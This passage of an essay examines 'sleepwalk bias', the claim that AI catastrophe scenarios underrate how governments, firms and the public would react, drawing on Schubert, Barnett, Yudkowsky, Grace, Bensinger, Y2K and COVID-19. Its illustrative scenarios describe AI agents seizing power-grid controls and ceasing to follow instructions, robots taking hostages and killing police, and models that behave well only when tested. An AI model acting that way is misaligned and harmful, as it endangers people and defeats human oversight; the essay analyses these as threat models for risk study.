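# Sleepwalk bias: judging whether the actors in AI future scenarios react as real ones would

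## What sleepwalk bias is and when inaction is likely

Sleepwalk bias is the tendency, when predicting, to underestimate how much people will do to avoid a bad outcome. The philosopher Stefan Schubert (2016), in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, gave the tendency its name. He was writing about existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of something about as bad, and much of the later argument over his idea concerns stories about advanced AI. An invented story of that kind shows the fault:

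In March 2029 an AI agent that schedules repairs for a power company gets hold of the company's switching controls and blacks out a region of four million people for two days, killing sixty. The agent's developer publishes a report and, in May, releases a stronger model, which power companies in eleven countries install. By 2031 its successors run most of the world's grids, and one winter night they stop following instructions.

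Whether or not the technology in this scenario is plausible, the people behave oddly. Sixty people die, and the only response is a report. No minister promises a law, no family sues, no insurer raises a premium, and the other power companies sign their contracts as if they had never heard of the blackout. The writer may have a reason for each missing reaction but doesn't give it.

People have published similar stories in earnest. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, wrote one in 2022, and *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (Matthew Barnett, 2023) quotes it as an example of what Barnett calls the assumption of an inattentive humanity. In Hobbhahn's story, somebody uses an AI model to make a virus that kills about a thousand people, and a medical model hacks a large computing cluster and tries to recruit strangers for an unexplained experiment. The public forgets each incident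 as fast as it would an oil spill. Schubert objected in a comment that people understand oil spills and so do not take one as a sign of many more to come, whereas harm from a new and poorly understood technology that grows more powerful every year would frighten them much more. Hobbhahn did give a reason for the inaction, which the blackout story does not. His reason, which one can doubt, was that the technology had changed but news audiences and their incentives had not.

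### Two causes

Schubert takes his examples from failed predictions of disaster. Marx expected the ruling classes to do nothing to prevent a bloody revolution. Others forecast environmental collapse, exhausted resources, or chaos from the Y2K bug, which made older software misread the year 2000. Schubert thinks that catastrophe was possible in most or all of these cases, and that people averted it by working hard and cleverly.

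The first cause he gives is mental effort. Extending a trend line is easier than working out what a few dozen governments and companies will do to bend it. Paul Schoemaker's 1995 article on business forecasting, *Scenario Planning*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, lends this some indirect support. It lists three reasons to expect people to predict too little change. They anchor on the present and adjust too little, they struggle to give proper weight to futures they have never pictured, and they are overconfident, which makes their range of possible futures too narrow. But these habits should make people underrate progress in AI as well, so they don't by themselves explain stories in which AI advances quickly and governments do nothing. Perhaps a writer who has spent months on the capability curve has corrected for these habits when predicting AI progress, but not when predicting how parliaments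 and voters will respond.

His other cause is that readers, and sometimes the writers themselves, mistake warnings for forecasts, and a warning read as a forecast is too pessimistic.

### Warning, conditional scenario and forecast

Using three terms instead of two makes the confusion easier to avoid. Someone who writes "AI agents will black out a whole country by 2030" without qualification could mean any of the following.

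- A warning is a statement of what will happen unless someone acts: "AI agents will black out a whole country by 2030 unless governments keep them away from switching controls."
- A conditional scenario is a story of what follows if stated assumptions hold, with no claim that they will: "Suppose that no government restricts AI agents in power grids and that the agents go on improving at today's rate. Then, by 2030, they black out a whole country."
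- A forecast is a statement of what will happen, with everyone's likely reactions counted in: "There is a 12% chance that AI agents will black out a whole country by 2030, allowing for the rules and precautions we expect in the meantime."

Simple probability connects them. Write R for a serious response and D for the disaster. Then

P(D) = P(R) × P(D given R) + P(no R) × P(D given no R).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of the blackout is 40% if nobody responds and 5% if somebody does, and that a response is 80% likely. The forecast is then 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.12, or 12%. The warning is based on the 40% figure, but someone who repeats that figure as a forecast overstates the danger more than threefold, even if they have made no mistake about the technology.

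*Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating*, an essay on the Substack Unfolding Atlas, argues that unstated assumptions about how society will respond may explain part of the large disagreement over AI risk. People who have all thought hard about the subject give very different probabilities, perhaps partly because some assume strict regulation and heavy spending on safety while others assume neither. The essay recommends stating the assumed response each time, so that one author can give both the warning and the forecast. That seems right, though nobody knows how much of the disagreement it would remove.

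Published scenarios differ in whether they are meant as predictions. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the UK's Government Office for Science, says of its futures that "They are not predictions"; they are for stress-testing policy, and the real future may mix elements of all of them. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* calls the group's own scenario AI 2027, a detailed story of AI development in the years to 2027, "a descriptive forecast". A reader who finds a passive government in the British scenarios can ask whether it is a useful case to plan for. In AI 2027, the same passivity would be a claim about what governments are likely to do.

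Authors sometimes prefer to leave the difference unclear. Schubert points out that "disaster, if nobody acts" alarms few people, since everyone knows that somebody will act. A flat prediction of disaster is self-defeating because it is more alarming, and so more likely to prompt the action that makes it false.

### A consideration and a law

Even if sleepwalk bias is common, some disasters that people foresee can still happen. Scott Adams, the cartoonist who drew *Dilbert*, went further and claimed in his Law of Slow Moving Disasters that humanity always finds a way out of a slow disaster it can see coming. His evidence was that food production grew fast enough to avert the famine Thomas Malthus had predicted, the Cold War ended without a nuclear exchange, drillers kept finding oil, and American debt had not wrecked the economy.

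Readers who discussed the law under Schubert's post disputed most of these examples. Malthus described what would happen if population grew without limit, but he did not think it had to, so Adams had mistaken a conditional statement for a forecast. The Cold War ended because the Soviet Union unexpectedly fell apart, which is not a clear case of people foreseeing a disaster and avoiding it. The American deficit was shrinking when Adams wrote, but the debt was still growing. One reader also wondered how many of the examples had ever been slow-moving disasters rather than things the press was excited about.

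Schubert's own claim is much more modest. He calls the bias a *pro tanto* consideration, meaning one that has some weight but that others may outweigh. If those who predict disasters tend to overlook how people would react, that is some reason to think their predictions are too gloomy. But he says that people might still be too optimistic about existential risk, all things considered, and that researchers who study such risks may have noticed the bias and overcorrected for it.

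Even the small claim has little evidence behind it. Schubert picked Y2K and the other cases because they fit, and another commenter pointed out that a real test would need a representative sample of past predictions and warnings, which is hard to assemble. It is also hard to tell afterwards whether people averted a disaster or it was never coming.

There are also cases that support the opposite law. A columnist at WRAL TechWire proposes "Brain's Law", the idea that people often refuse to do even what obviously must be done, and his main example is climate change. Because one law or the other can explain any outcome after the fact, the pair can't be used to predict what people will do. Readers of AI scenarios need to know under what conditions people act or fail to act.

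### Five conditions for sleepwalking

Commenters had also put historical counterexamples to Schubert. In 1914 the diplomats had more than a month and still got a world war. The crew of the Titanic had over two and a half hours and did not fill the lifeboats. Traders in 2008 relied on the monetary authorities to have abolished serious recessions. Schubert answered that he had never denied that sleepwalking occurs, only that it occurs as often as people think, and he added a list of circumstances that make it more likely:

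1. The catastrophe comes too fast for anyone to react.
2. It is unclear whether it will come at all, or the actors who matter cannot easily observe it. He names the financial crisis and, possibly, artificial general intelligence.
3. People can see it, but it is not salient enough, above all to voters, to displace more immediate worries. His example is climate change.
4. Conflict stands in the way, as in 1914, or free-riding does, where each party waits for the others to bear the cost. Climate change appears here again.
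5. The problem is technically harder than people first thought.

Speed, poor visibility and, "in a way", low salience make it harder to see the disaster in time. Conflict and technical difficulty make it harder to act after somebody has seen it. The distinction is useful because the two kinds of failure look different in a story. If nobody saw the danger, we would expect no reaction, but if people saw it and could not agree or could not fix it, there should be hearings, failed treaties and abandoned repairs.

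For AI, the evidence falls on both sides of the split. Speed matters only relative to the institutions that have to respond, and *The case for United Nations leadership on AI* (2026), an opinion piece in the Mail & Guardian, argues that the most advanced systems are gaining capabilities and autonomy faster than those institutions can keep up. Visibility can also be poor. According to Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*, OpenAI's agents attacked the technology firm Hugging Face for days in July 2026 before the firm raised the alarm. That was a failure to observe, but a delay of days would not keep a government passive for two years.

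Visibility also depends on who is looking. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse*, compares AI progress to a race car passing the stands at 150 or 400 miles an hour. An engineer knows the difference, but a spectator sees a flash either way. A specialist agency and an ordinary voter may therefore react to a new model at quite different times.

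Adams's law has the most trouble with salience, because a slow threat gives people time to act but also removes the pressure to do so. The Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, describes "Slow Problems" that develop over decades or longer and so outlast every budget and planning cycle. American political appointees stay about two years on average and treat such problems as low priority, if they notice them, while the media wait until there are deaths to report. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) concludes that fast progress on global AI rules may become politically possible only in a crisis. If so, we should expect little action before the first large incident and a good deal after it, a pattern that the COVID-19 pandemic also fits.

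Two opinion pieces describe obstacles to the ability to act. In the Mail & Guardian piece, the American government fears that binding limits would let China get ahead, and the Chinese government has strategic reasons to resist rules that others wrote. The Common Dreams article reports the same fear among companies, citing Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic and resigned in protest. He says developers who worry about the technology are afraid to slow down alone. The article also quotes Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, who says there is as yet no plan for aligning superintelligence, which means getting AI that is far more capable than humans to pursue what people want. The two pieces show that the obstacles exist, but they give little evidence of how often such obstacles have stopped people.

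Technical difficulty fits awkwardly on this list because it explains bad outcomes better than it explains inaction. People who try to solve a hard problem and fail aren't sleepwalking. Climate change is also hard to classify. Schubert uses it as an example of sleepwalking, while Chatonsky (2026), in *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?*, uses it as an example of a risk that humanity takes seriously, which he thinks it barely does with AI. He cites the Paris Agreement and hundreds of billions of dollars of spending, but adds that none of it is enough. The two writers need not disagree about any fact, since a response can be measured by the effort people make or by whether it works. A scenario can get either of these wrong.

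Schubert ends with a guess that predicted sleepwalking varies less than actual sleepwalking, because forecasters don't distinguish enough between situations that favour it and situations that don't. For example, if inaction were scored from 0 (everybody does all they can) to 10 (nobody does anything), four dangers might turn out at 1, 2, 3 and 10 when forecasters had predicted 5, 6, 6 and 7. The forecasters would have predicted too much inaction on average (6 against 4) and for three of the four dangers, but too little for the one that ends in disaster. Nobody has collected real scores of this kind. But if the guess is right, it would be a mistake to subtract the same amount from every alarming prediction, and inaction has to be estimated separately for each danger.

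### Actors and internal consistency

An actor is anyone in a scenario who can change its course, and nearly all the actors who matter in AI scenarios fall into four groups. Governments include legislatures, regulators, courts and armed forces, at home and abroad. Firms include the developer at the centre of the scenario and the companies that buy from it, insure it or lend it money. The public includes people acting as voters, users, workers and protesters. Rival developers are the other companies or states building similar systems. They are a separate group because a setback for one developer often gives its rivals an opportunity.

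A reaction is what an actor does because of an event in the scenario. It may slow AI development, speed it up or change nothing. After the blackout, a rival might delay its own agent for more tests, or release it sooner to win customers who are considering other suppliers. A defence ministry might see such agents as a danger to the grid or as a weapon. Sleepwalk bias, as Schubert describes it, concerns only people's efforts to avoid harm, so a writer who corrects for it alone could still leave out reactions that make matters worse.

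A scenario is internally consistent when its events and its actors' behaviour fit together. Internal consistency is a familiar standard in scenario planning, the business practice of preparing for several possible futures at once. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which the climate scenarios in 24 large Australian companies' public reports were assessed for internal consistency, plausibility, coherence and transparency. Most of the companies gave little detail about their assumptions, which makes consistency hard to check because readers cannot tell whether events fit assumptions that are not written down.

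An actor behaves consistently when its actions follow from what it knows, wants and can do at that point in the story. The government in the blackout story knows that sixty people are dead, presumably wants to win the next election, and can pass a law, so its silence is inconsistent. The writer could repair this in several ways. The power company might blame a storm and hide the real cause from voters for three years. A war might begin in April and leave the grid short of engineers, so that ministers judge the agents indispensable. Or parliament might ban agents from switching controls within weeks, and the successors might get in later through a repair contractor whom the ban does not cover. Each version gives the people a reason for what they do, but none is especially likely, and someone offering the story as a forecast would still have to argue for the one they chose.

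## The argument that AI narratives underdraw reactions, and the replies

Schubert bases his worry about AI stories on predictions of other disasters. If people who predict disasters usually leave out what others will do to avoid them, then people who write about AI disasters probably do the same. The inference depends on how good the evidence for this habit is and on whether AI resembles the other cases.

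### The Limits to Growth and Y2K

The best-known prediction that the world would run short of resources came from *The Limits to Growth* (1972), by Meadows, Meadows and colleagues, which sold ten million copies. It reported simulations from World3, a computer model linking population, industry, food, pollution and natural resources. Hayes (2012), in American Scientist's *Computation and the Human Predicament*, describes the model's persistent result as overshoot followed by collapse, in which growth continues past what the planet can support and then everything falls.

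Hayes thinks the most carefully argued rebuttal came from the University of Sussex. In *Models of doom*, Cole and his colleagues objected that the model's equations left out adaptation. When copper grows scarce, for example, its price rises, and people look for more of it, use less or switch to something else. Schubert made the same complaint four decades later.

The complaint is only partly fair. Meadows and colleagues did test reactions. In one run they stopped population growth in 1975 and the growth of industrial capital in 1985. This prevented the severe collapse, although resource shortages still eventually cut output. Runs that combined new technology with a change in what people wanted did better. Meadows and colleagues even called the problem "easily solvable if human society decided to act". But they imposed these reactions from outside the model, at dates they chose, and the model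 includes no estimate of how likely any government was to act this way. The runs are conditional scenarios. According to Wikipedia's *The Limits to Growth*, Meadows and colleagues called them predictions "only in the most limited sense of the word". Many readers missed this, and it is a common misconception that the book predicted collapse by 2000.

The book is also a poor example of a disaster that people averted, because the date of its predicted collapse hasn't passed. Herrington (2022), who compared later versions of the scenarios with real data, summarises the original claim as a sharp decline in the first half of this century "without change". Wikipedia puts the collapses somewhat later. If the collapse never comes, the reason may be that the model was bad, not that people prevented it. Hayes worked through the model's 150 equations and was no more confident in its predictions afterwards.

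Very little went wrong at Y2K, but people still disagree about why. Programmers had spent years and a great deal of money on repairs. Sceptics point out that countries which did much less also had only minor failures. Defenders of the repairs answer that those countries depended less on old software, and that many got corrected versions from suppliers abroad.

The quiet New Year can't by itself settle whether the danger was real. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in 1999 somebody gave a 50% chance that unrepaired software would cause a disaster and, if it would, a 90% chance that repairs would prevent it. They should have expected a quiet January with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95. After a quiet January, the chance that the danger had been real was 0.45 / 0.95, or about 47%, barely below the original 50%. If they had been certain that the repairs would work, it would have stayed at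 exactly 50%. To learn much, they would have had to compare repaired with unrepaired systems, which is why the argument is about the countries that did little.

Both cases are hand-picked, and nobody has yet scored the representative sample of warnings that one of Schubert's commenters asked for. Scoring it would take more than checking which disasters happened. Sleepwalk bias is a mistake about people's efforts, so a scorer would have to compare what each warning's author expected people to do with what they did, and most warnings don't include that expectation. It is also easy to pick cases for the other side. A reader of Schubert's post quoted a commenter on Scott Adams's blog, who gave the Second World War and the ruin of major fisheries as disasters that people had seen coming. That commenter added that survivors, and children who never knew how good things were before, tend to judge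 such events mildly. The general bias seems plausible, but the evidence for it is a handful of anecdotes, at least one of which is doubtful.

### Predictions that change their own outcome

Even a forecaster with no bias can look like a victim of it if people act on the forecast. Suppose that a respected agency announces a probability p that some disaster will happen, and that people take more precautions the higher p is, so that the true probability becomes

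0.6 − 0.5p.

If the agency announces 0, nobody prepares and the true probability is 0.6. If it notices this and announces 0.6, people take precautions and the probability falls to 0.3. If it then announces 0.3, people take fewer precautions and the probability rises to 0.45. The only accurate announcement is 0.4, the solution to p = 0.6 − 0.5p, which mathematicians call a fixed point. An agency that kept correcting itself would approach 0.4 through 0.6, 0.3, 0.45, 0.375, 0.4125 and so on, with each error half the size of the one before.

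That happens because people in the example react moderately. If they reacted three times as strongly, so that the true probability was 0.9 − 1.5p (or zero where the formula is negative), there would still be a fixed point, at 0.36. But an agency that revised its forecast step by step would miss by more each time, until its forecasts alternated between 0.9 and 0.

In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani and, separately, Herbert Simon showed that a public forecast can allow for its own effect and still be right, provided that the outcome changes continuously with the announcement. Simon's example was an election poll that sways voters. A reader of *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* illustrates the idea with a square graph of the true probability against the announced one. An unbroken curve from the left edge of the square to the right must cross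 the diagonal, where the two probabilities are equal.

The proviso matters if, for example, a government acts only when the announced chance is at least 50%, and its action cuts the true chance from 60% to 10%. Any announcement of 50% or more then makes the true chance 10%, and any lower one leaves it at 60%, so no number the agency announces can be right. The agency can avoid this problem by giving a conditional forecast, such as "60% if the government does nothing, 10% if it acts", which stays true whatever anyone does next.

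The same essay observes that climate scientists tend to sound more alarmed in the popular media than in their papers, and suggests that they fear reducing the worry that drives climate policy. In the first example, an agency that wanted the lowest possible risk would announce 1, which would bring the true figure down to 0.1 and make the agency look absurdly pessimistic. People would stop listening after it had done this once or twice. Optimistic predictions can also defeat themselves, as the announcement of 0 did. Schubert says this could happen with his own idea, because fewer people would work on existential risk if enough of them concluded from it that others would deal with the problem.

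All of these calculations assume that a frightening prediction makes the disaster less likely, but it may not. Gizmodo's *Yet Another Piece of AI-Pilled Speculative Fiction Has Gone Dangerously Viral* describes the reception of *Europe 2031*, a story in which Europe fails to act on AI while the United States and China take control. Members of the European Parliament have read it, unofficial talks between British and German diplomats drew on it, and Gizmodo quotes the Guardian on the "feverish discussion" of European technological independence that followed. So a story about inaction provoked a reaction, which was a wish for Europe to build more of its own technology. That might well help with the danger in the story, which is dependence on other powers. But it might worsen the danger of several powers racing to build systems they can't control, and then announcing a higher probability of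 disaster would raise the true probability.

### A story in which people forget

The argument about AI began with particular stories. One of them, Hobbhahn's from 2022, shows how hard it is to tell whether a writer has left reactions out. Schubert had objected that people would not forget AI incidents as they forget oil spills, and the story's details strengthen his objection.

In Hobbhahn's 2030s, hackers steal a drug company's AI model and publish it. Somebody uses it to design a pathogen and releases it at Dubai airport. It kills about a thousand people, and a slightly different one could have killed two billion. No major law follows, and the news moves on after a week. In the 2040s, an AI that controls a company's robots takes members of high society hostage and kills an entire police unit. Programmers eventually switch it off and wipe the robots' memory, and the robots return to their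 normal jobs the next day. Yet in the 2020s of the same story, a court sends a man to prison for a couple of years because his chatbot insulted a thousand people on Twitter and incited violence. It is hard to see why a society that jails a man for what his chatbot said would let robots that had killed people return to work so soon.

However, the public in the story does demand regulation, much as it demanded regulation of banks after 2008, and governments pass laws. In Hobbhahn's account, these laws achieve next to nothing because AI is hard to define in a statute, regulators are too close to the companies, and ministers are afraid to damage an industry that pays so much tax. A good part of Barnett's example of an inattentive humanity is therefore about people who notice the problem and try to regulate it without success.

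In another AI story, *Survival without dignity*, the American authorities, by contrast, react almost at once. They class AI systems as immigrants and put them in the queue for work visas, which amounts to an instant ban. Because applicants must appear in person, the rule gives somebody a reason to build the first good walking robots, which print themselves new fingers outside the embassy in Abu Dhabi to get past the fingerprint check. The scenario is a joke, but real regulation is sometimes also quick, forceful and more or less useless.

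Barnett expected a better response. His 2023 post listed reactions that had come while AI was, in his view, still fairly harmless and had tiny economic effects: a British summit on AI safety, a hearing in Congress, a statement by leading scientists about extinction, an open letter calling for a pause, and an executive order from President Biden, which his successor revoked in January 2025. The timing suggested to Barnett that progress in language models had prompted these reactions, more than any special push by people who were already worried. If so, further progress should prompt more reactions.

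He gave three reasons to expect the trend to continue. The first was that people think ahead and often listen to experts, and the second was that they naturally care about not being killed by AI. The third was that he expected a slow takeoff, meaning a transition to very powerful AI that takes years and has large visible effects before it is complete. That would let researchers demonstrate failures and regulators learn from them.

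Unusually for this debate, he also made a checkable forecast. He put the chance at 60 to 90% that before 2035 the United States would adopt safety rules with sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. Deception here means that a model behaves well in a test because it is being tested. His examples of sensible requirements were rigorous tests in a simulated world, a separate "lie detector" model, and interrogating the model after altering its internal weights, which he compared to getting it drunk. The wide range makes it easier to count the forecast as correct, and a loose reading of "sensible" would make it easier still, but the forecast is a real commitment.

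The forecast is about whether the rules will exist, and Barnett said he wasn't claiming that any of these methods would be foolproof. He worried more about hasty and badly designed rules than about a lack of them. His example was the American copyright law of 1998, which made it a crime to bypass digital locks even where the copying itself was legal. Some critics blame that law for discouraging research on cryptography. Barnett also granted that AI might be so hard to control that no normal amount of regulation would be enough, though he saw no strong evidence for this. Pessimists think there is such evidence, and most of the later disagreement is about this point.

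### Whether people need a fire alarm

Barnett traced the assumption he disputed partly to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how to make very capable AI safe. Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) begins with a 1968 psychology experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill out a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Five of eight groups of three students didn't report the smoke, even when it made them cough. Students who were alone reported it 75% of the time, while students who sat with two actors pretending not to care reported it 10% of the time.

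Yudkowsky argues that people are less afraid of the fire than of looking foolish. Each person tries to appear calm, sees that the others appear calm, and stays put. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, since most alarms are false. But everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so anyone can leave without embarrassment.

For artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any intellectual work a person can, he thinks no such signal will come, because the evidence will always be open to dispute. Even the people doing the work misjudge how close they are. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. AI researchers surveyed in 2017 gave a median estimate of 121 years for the automation of all occupations, but 44 years for the automation of all tasks. He therefore expects anyone who waits for certainty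 to act too late to help much in the best case and, in the average case, to "not act at all until after it's essentially over", as MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quotes him.

The historical examples show only that people are bad at predicting when a technology will arrive, which is a narrower claim than the conclusion needs. A government can restrict something that frightens it without any opinion on when the next version is coming, and a family can sue over a death without a view on artificial general intelligence. Barnett makes a similar criticism. He thinks the essay fits a scenario Yudkowsky described in a 2011 debate, in which a small team builds "a brain in a box in a basement" and it improves itself within weeks or hours. If AI has no large effects until then, society has nothing to react to, but a slow takeoff would give it plenty.

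Grace (2021), a researcher at AI Impacts, criticized the fire alarm metaphor, arguing that alarms don't work that well even for fires. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, a fire alarm rings and the person surrounded by actors still doesn't leave. In another test, people hear an alarm and wait for someone to tell them what to do, then get up promptly when a person in a vest appears. She thinks alarms mostly alert people who haven't noticed the fire, or give people a reason to leave that doesn't depend on courage, such as an order from the authorities or an unbearable noise.

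Her alternative is that concern usually builds up by degrees. One person says there is a smell, another thinks it might be smoke, someone goes to look, and the worried ones make it less embarrassing for the rest. The fear of looking silly slows this down without stopping it. She gives several cases in which people became careful although nothing like an alarm had gone off:

- A few scientists worried about the ozone layer, an American scientific report in 1976 found the evidence strong, and bans on the responsible chemicals followed.
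- A small number of biologists worried about experiments that recombine DNA, and the concern grew into the Asilomar conference on their safety, though other scientists opposed them to the end.
- Even Hiroshima, which everybody could see, was not a clear signal to leave the building. Three days later Japan had not surrendered and the United States bombed Nagasaki.

Grace admits that she isn't good at thinking of examples and that some of hers come from a quick look at Wikipedia, so they are no more a representative sample than Schubert's. She also concedes that the gradual process "doesn't look obviously up to the challenge" of AI. A reader of her essay *Beyond fire alarms* made the good point that alarms may be rare for nearly every danger, but that this is itself bad, because people then never get common knowledge that it is time to act. Grace's examples show that people can do without an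 alarm, but not that they do as well without one.

In Yudkowsky's picture, the years just before the end look much like earlier years, whereas in Grace's some people worry early, half-measures follow, people argue over whether those went too far, and all of this slowly increases. A scenario writer who uses Yudkowsky's picture needs either an AI that stays hidden or evidence that never builds up. If the scenario is full of visible AI accidents, the writer has to explain why nobody treats them as mounting evidence.

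### How much society would have to do

The most useful exchange took place on Twitter in 2023, after Rob Bensinger of MIRI published ten reasons why he expected artificial general intelligence to end in ruin. *AGI ruin mostly rests on strong claims about alignment and deployment* (Bensinger, 2023) reproduces the main comments. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who funds work on AI risk, thought that MIRI's case was "almost more about sociology than computer science". It seemed to depend on people reacting too late, refusing to give up benefits and failing to coordinate, and he thought it looked overconfident because such things are so hard to predict. Schubert noticed that nine of the ten reasons concerned AI systems and only one, which Bensinger treated more briefly, concerned society. This made the list a good case for taking the danger seriously but a weaker one for expecting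 the worst.

Part of Bensinger's answer is that one can't call a response inadequate before saying what an adequate one would be. Someone who thinks a slowdown is unnecessary will hear that governments haven't capped large training runs and ask why they should.

His main answer is that he makes strong claims about AI but only weak ones about people. One of his weak claims is that if fifty random large AI companies were able to use a dangerous AI, at least one would. This can be likely even if each company is unlikely to use it. If each had a 5% chance of doing so, to take an invented number, and they decided independently, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%.

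With three companies instead of fifty, however, the same calculation gives 14%, and the number of companies depends partly on society, through licences, export controls, mergers and what the armed forces allow. Moskovitz made this point when he replied that regulation, races between developers and the decision to publish models are all part of the societal response. Bensinger agreed that social claims matter, but thought they mattered less. He said that two people who disagree about how readily Mark Zuckerberg would put the world at risk might disagree about whether a careful project has eight months or twelve to prevent disaster.

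The same arithmetic applies to reactions. If twenty governments are each as inhibited as the student between the two actors, with a 10% chance of acting, the chance that at least one acts is 88%. But one careful government is usually not enough to prevent a disaster that a single reckless company could cause.

Bensinger also denied assuming that people would stay calm. He thought it quite possible that they would panic and ban things. That might delay superintelligence by five years or, amazingly, twenty, but if it came in 2055 instead of 2035, he would still expect catastrophe because nobody would have learned to control it. He thought the bans would make matters worse in some cases.

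Schubert replied with an argument that he thought many people would find natural:

1. Whether there will be an AI catastrophe depends on how society responds.
2. It is uncertain how society will respond.
3. So it is uncertain whether there will be a catastrophe, and its probability isn't very high.

Bensinger accepted there was a tension. He said uncertainty about society was one of the largest reasons he still had any hope. But he thought the response would have to be so large and unprecedented that one could be fairly confident, even without knowing the details, that it wouldn't happen. He quoted Yudkowsky, who had told the researcher Richard Ngo in a discussion that he had no detailed forecast of what governments would do, only a general scepticism about political events that go better than any political event has ever gone.

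In 2021, Yudkowsky roughly estimated that an effort on the scale of the Second World War would begin to gain significant time, and said the world would not come near it. He later lowered his estimate somewhat, after the researcher Carl Shulman pointed out that the supply of advanced chips depends on a single maker of lithography machines, the Dutch company ASML. Controlling AI chips might then need only as much cooperation as the First World War. That is still a great deal, but the estimate fell because of a fact about manufacturing, not about how much people care, so the required response can turn out smaller than a pessimist thinks.

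It is also wrong to treat "this has never happened" as nearly decisive. In 1955, one could have ruled out the Apollo programme on the same grounds, because no nation had ever committed so many resources in peacetime. Unprecedented efforts do occasionally happen, which suggests a probability that is low but perhaps not tiny.

### Reacting in time and reacting well

One formula covers most of the positions:

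P(catastrophe) = P(danger) × [1 − P(reaction in time) × P(it works)].

Danger means that a catastrophe would follow if nobody reacted. The chance that the reaction works assumes that the danger is real and the reaction came in time. This is the formula from the discussion of warnings and forecasts, but it splits "serious response" in two because a response can be serious and still fail.

Take the danger as 0.5 and the chance of a timely reaction as 0.6. If the reaction has a 0.5 chance of working, the probability of catastrophe is 0.5 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.35. If it has a 0.1 chance, the result is 0.5 × (1 − 0.06) = 0.47. Other values, with the danger still at 0.5, give these probabilities of catastrophe:

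| Chance of a timely reaction | Works with chance 0.1 | Works with chance 0.5 | Works with chance 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.485 | 0.425 | 0.365 |
| 0.6 | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| 0.9 | 0.455 | 0.275 | 0.095 |

A writer who wrongly assumes that nobody will react gets 0.5 in every case. If reactions usually work, the right answer may be less than half that. If they hardly ever work, the writer is almost right about the catastrophe despite being wrong about how people behave. Schubert and Barnett argue mainly that the number in the table's first column should be high. Bensinger can accept that, because he thinks the truth is near the 0.1 column or to the left of it.

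Schubert's three-line argument has the same gap. Suppose the probability of catastrophe is 0.95 if people don't react in time, and we know nothing about whether they will. If a timely reaction has a 0.8 chance of working, the overall probability of catastrophe could be anywhere from 0.19 to 0.95, so ignorance about society is a good reason not to be confident of doom. If it has a 0.05 chance of working, the range is only from about 0.90 to 0.95. The conclusion follows only if society's response makes a large difference, which Bensinger denies.

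Much of the dispute is therefore about whether a reaction would work, which depends on how hard AI is to control, how many developers there are and how well governments enforce their rules. Hearings, summits and executive orders show that people are paying attention. That bears on whether they will react in time, but it can't settle whether the reaction will work. Yudkowsky's fire-alarm essay is an exception because it is about timing, so Grace's and Barnett's objections apply to it directly.

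The formula leaves out reactions that do harm. Letting the chance of working go below zero would include them. A value of −0.1, with the other numbers unchanged, gives 0.5 × (1 + 0.06) = 0.53. The formula also doesn't show that success depends on how time is used, since a ban that gives researchers twenty more years works only if they use those years well.

A less obvious mistake is to ignore that danger and difficulty go together. Suppose a timely reaction happens with chance 0.6, and there are two equally likely possibilities. In one, AI is easy to control, the danger is 0.1 and a timely reaction works with chance 0.9. In the other, AI is hard to control, the danger is 0.9 and a timely reaction works with chance 0.1. Averaging first gives a danger of 0.5, a success rate of 0.5 and a catastrophe probability of 0.35. Calculating each possibility separately gives catastrophe probabilities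 of 0.046 and 0.846, which average about 0.45. Nearly all the danger comes from the possibility in which reactions usually fail, so among cases where the danger is real, a timely reaction works only 18% of the time. The success rate of past efforts may therefore be too optimistic for AI, even if every success was genuine, because people may have succeeded where the problem was easy.

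## COVID-19: poor preparation and a strong late reaction

COVID-19 is a better test of how people react than Y2K, because few people doubt that the danger was real and there are detailed records of who did what and when. Both sides of the argument about AI can cite it, because most governments prepared badly and started late, but they and their citizens then did more than many forecasters had thought possible.

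### Three advantages that governments wasted

During the first wave, Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, drew a pessimistic comparison between the pandemic and a slow AI takeoff. *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (Krakovna 2020) follows the researcher Paul Christiano in defining a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, roughly six times the recent rate. A slow takeoff seems safer than a sudden one because institutions could learn from weaker AI systems, act on warning signs, and agree in time that there is a serious problem. Krakovna argues that the pandemic offered all three opportunities and that most of the world's institutions wasted them.

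She points to SARS, an earlier coronavirus that spread less easily, as a case of learning from experience. Governments learned some useful lessons from it, but these didn't carry over to COVID-19, which differed in important ways. For example, people without symptoms could pass it on. General AI might also differ from its weaker predecessors in ways that make the old precautions fail.

Experts had been warning of a coronavirus outbreak for years. Western countries then had at least a month to prepare while the epidemic spread in China, but most did not use it to buy protective equipment or build up testing. These precautions were cheap and the risk was easy to understand, so Krakovna expects governments to do worse with a risk that is harder to picture.

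Consensus also came late. In March 2020 people were still calling the virus "just like the flu", and anyone who wanted to act in time had to risk looking hysterical. She expects the same with AI, where people can dismiss each advance as not real AI, so she thinks Yudkowsky's fire-alarm argument would hold even in a slow takeoff. She concludes that, without more competent institutions, a slow takeoff may not be much safer than a fast one.

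Krakovna called her argument fairly speculative, and she was writing about only a few months of one disaster. Britain has since examined its own handling of the pandemic at length, and the findings mostly support her.

### The British record

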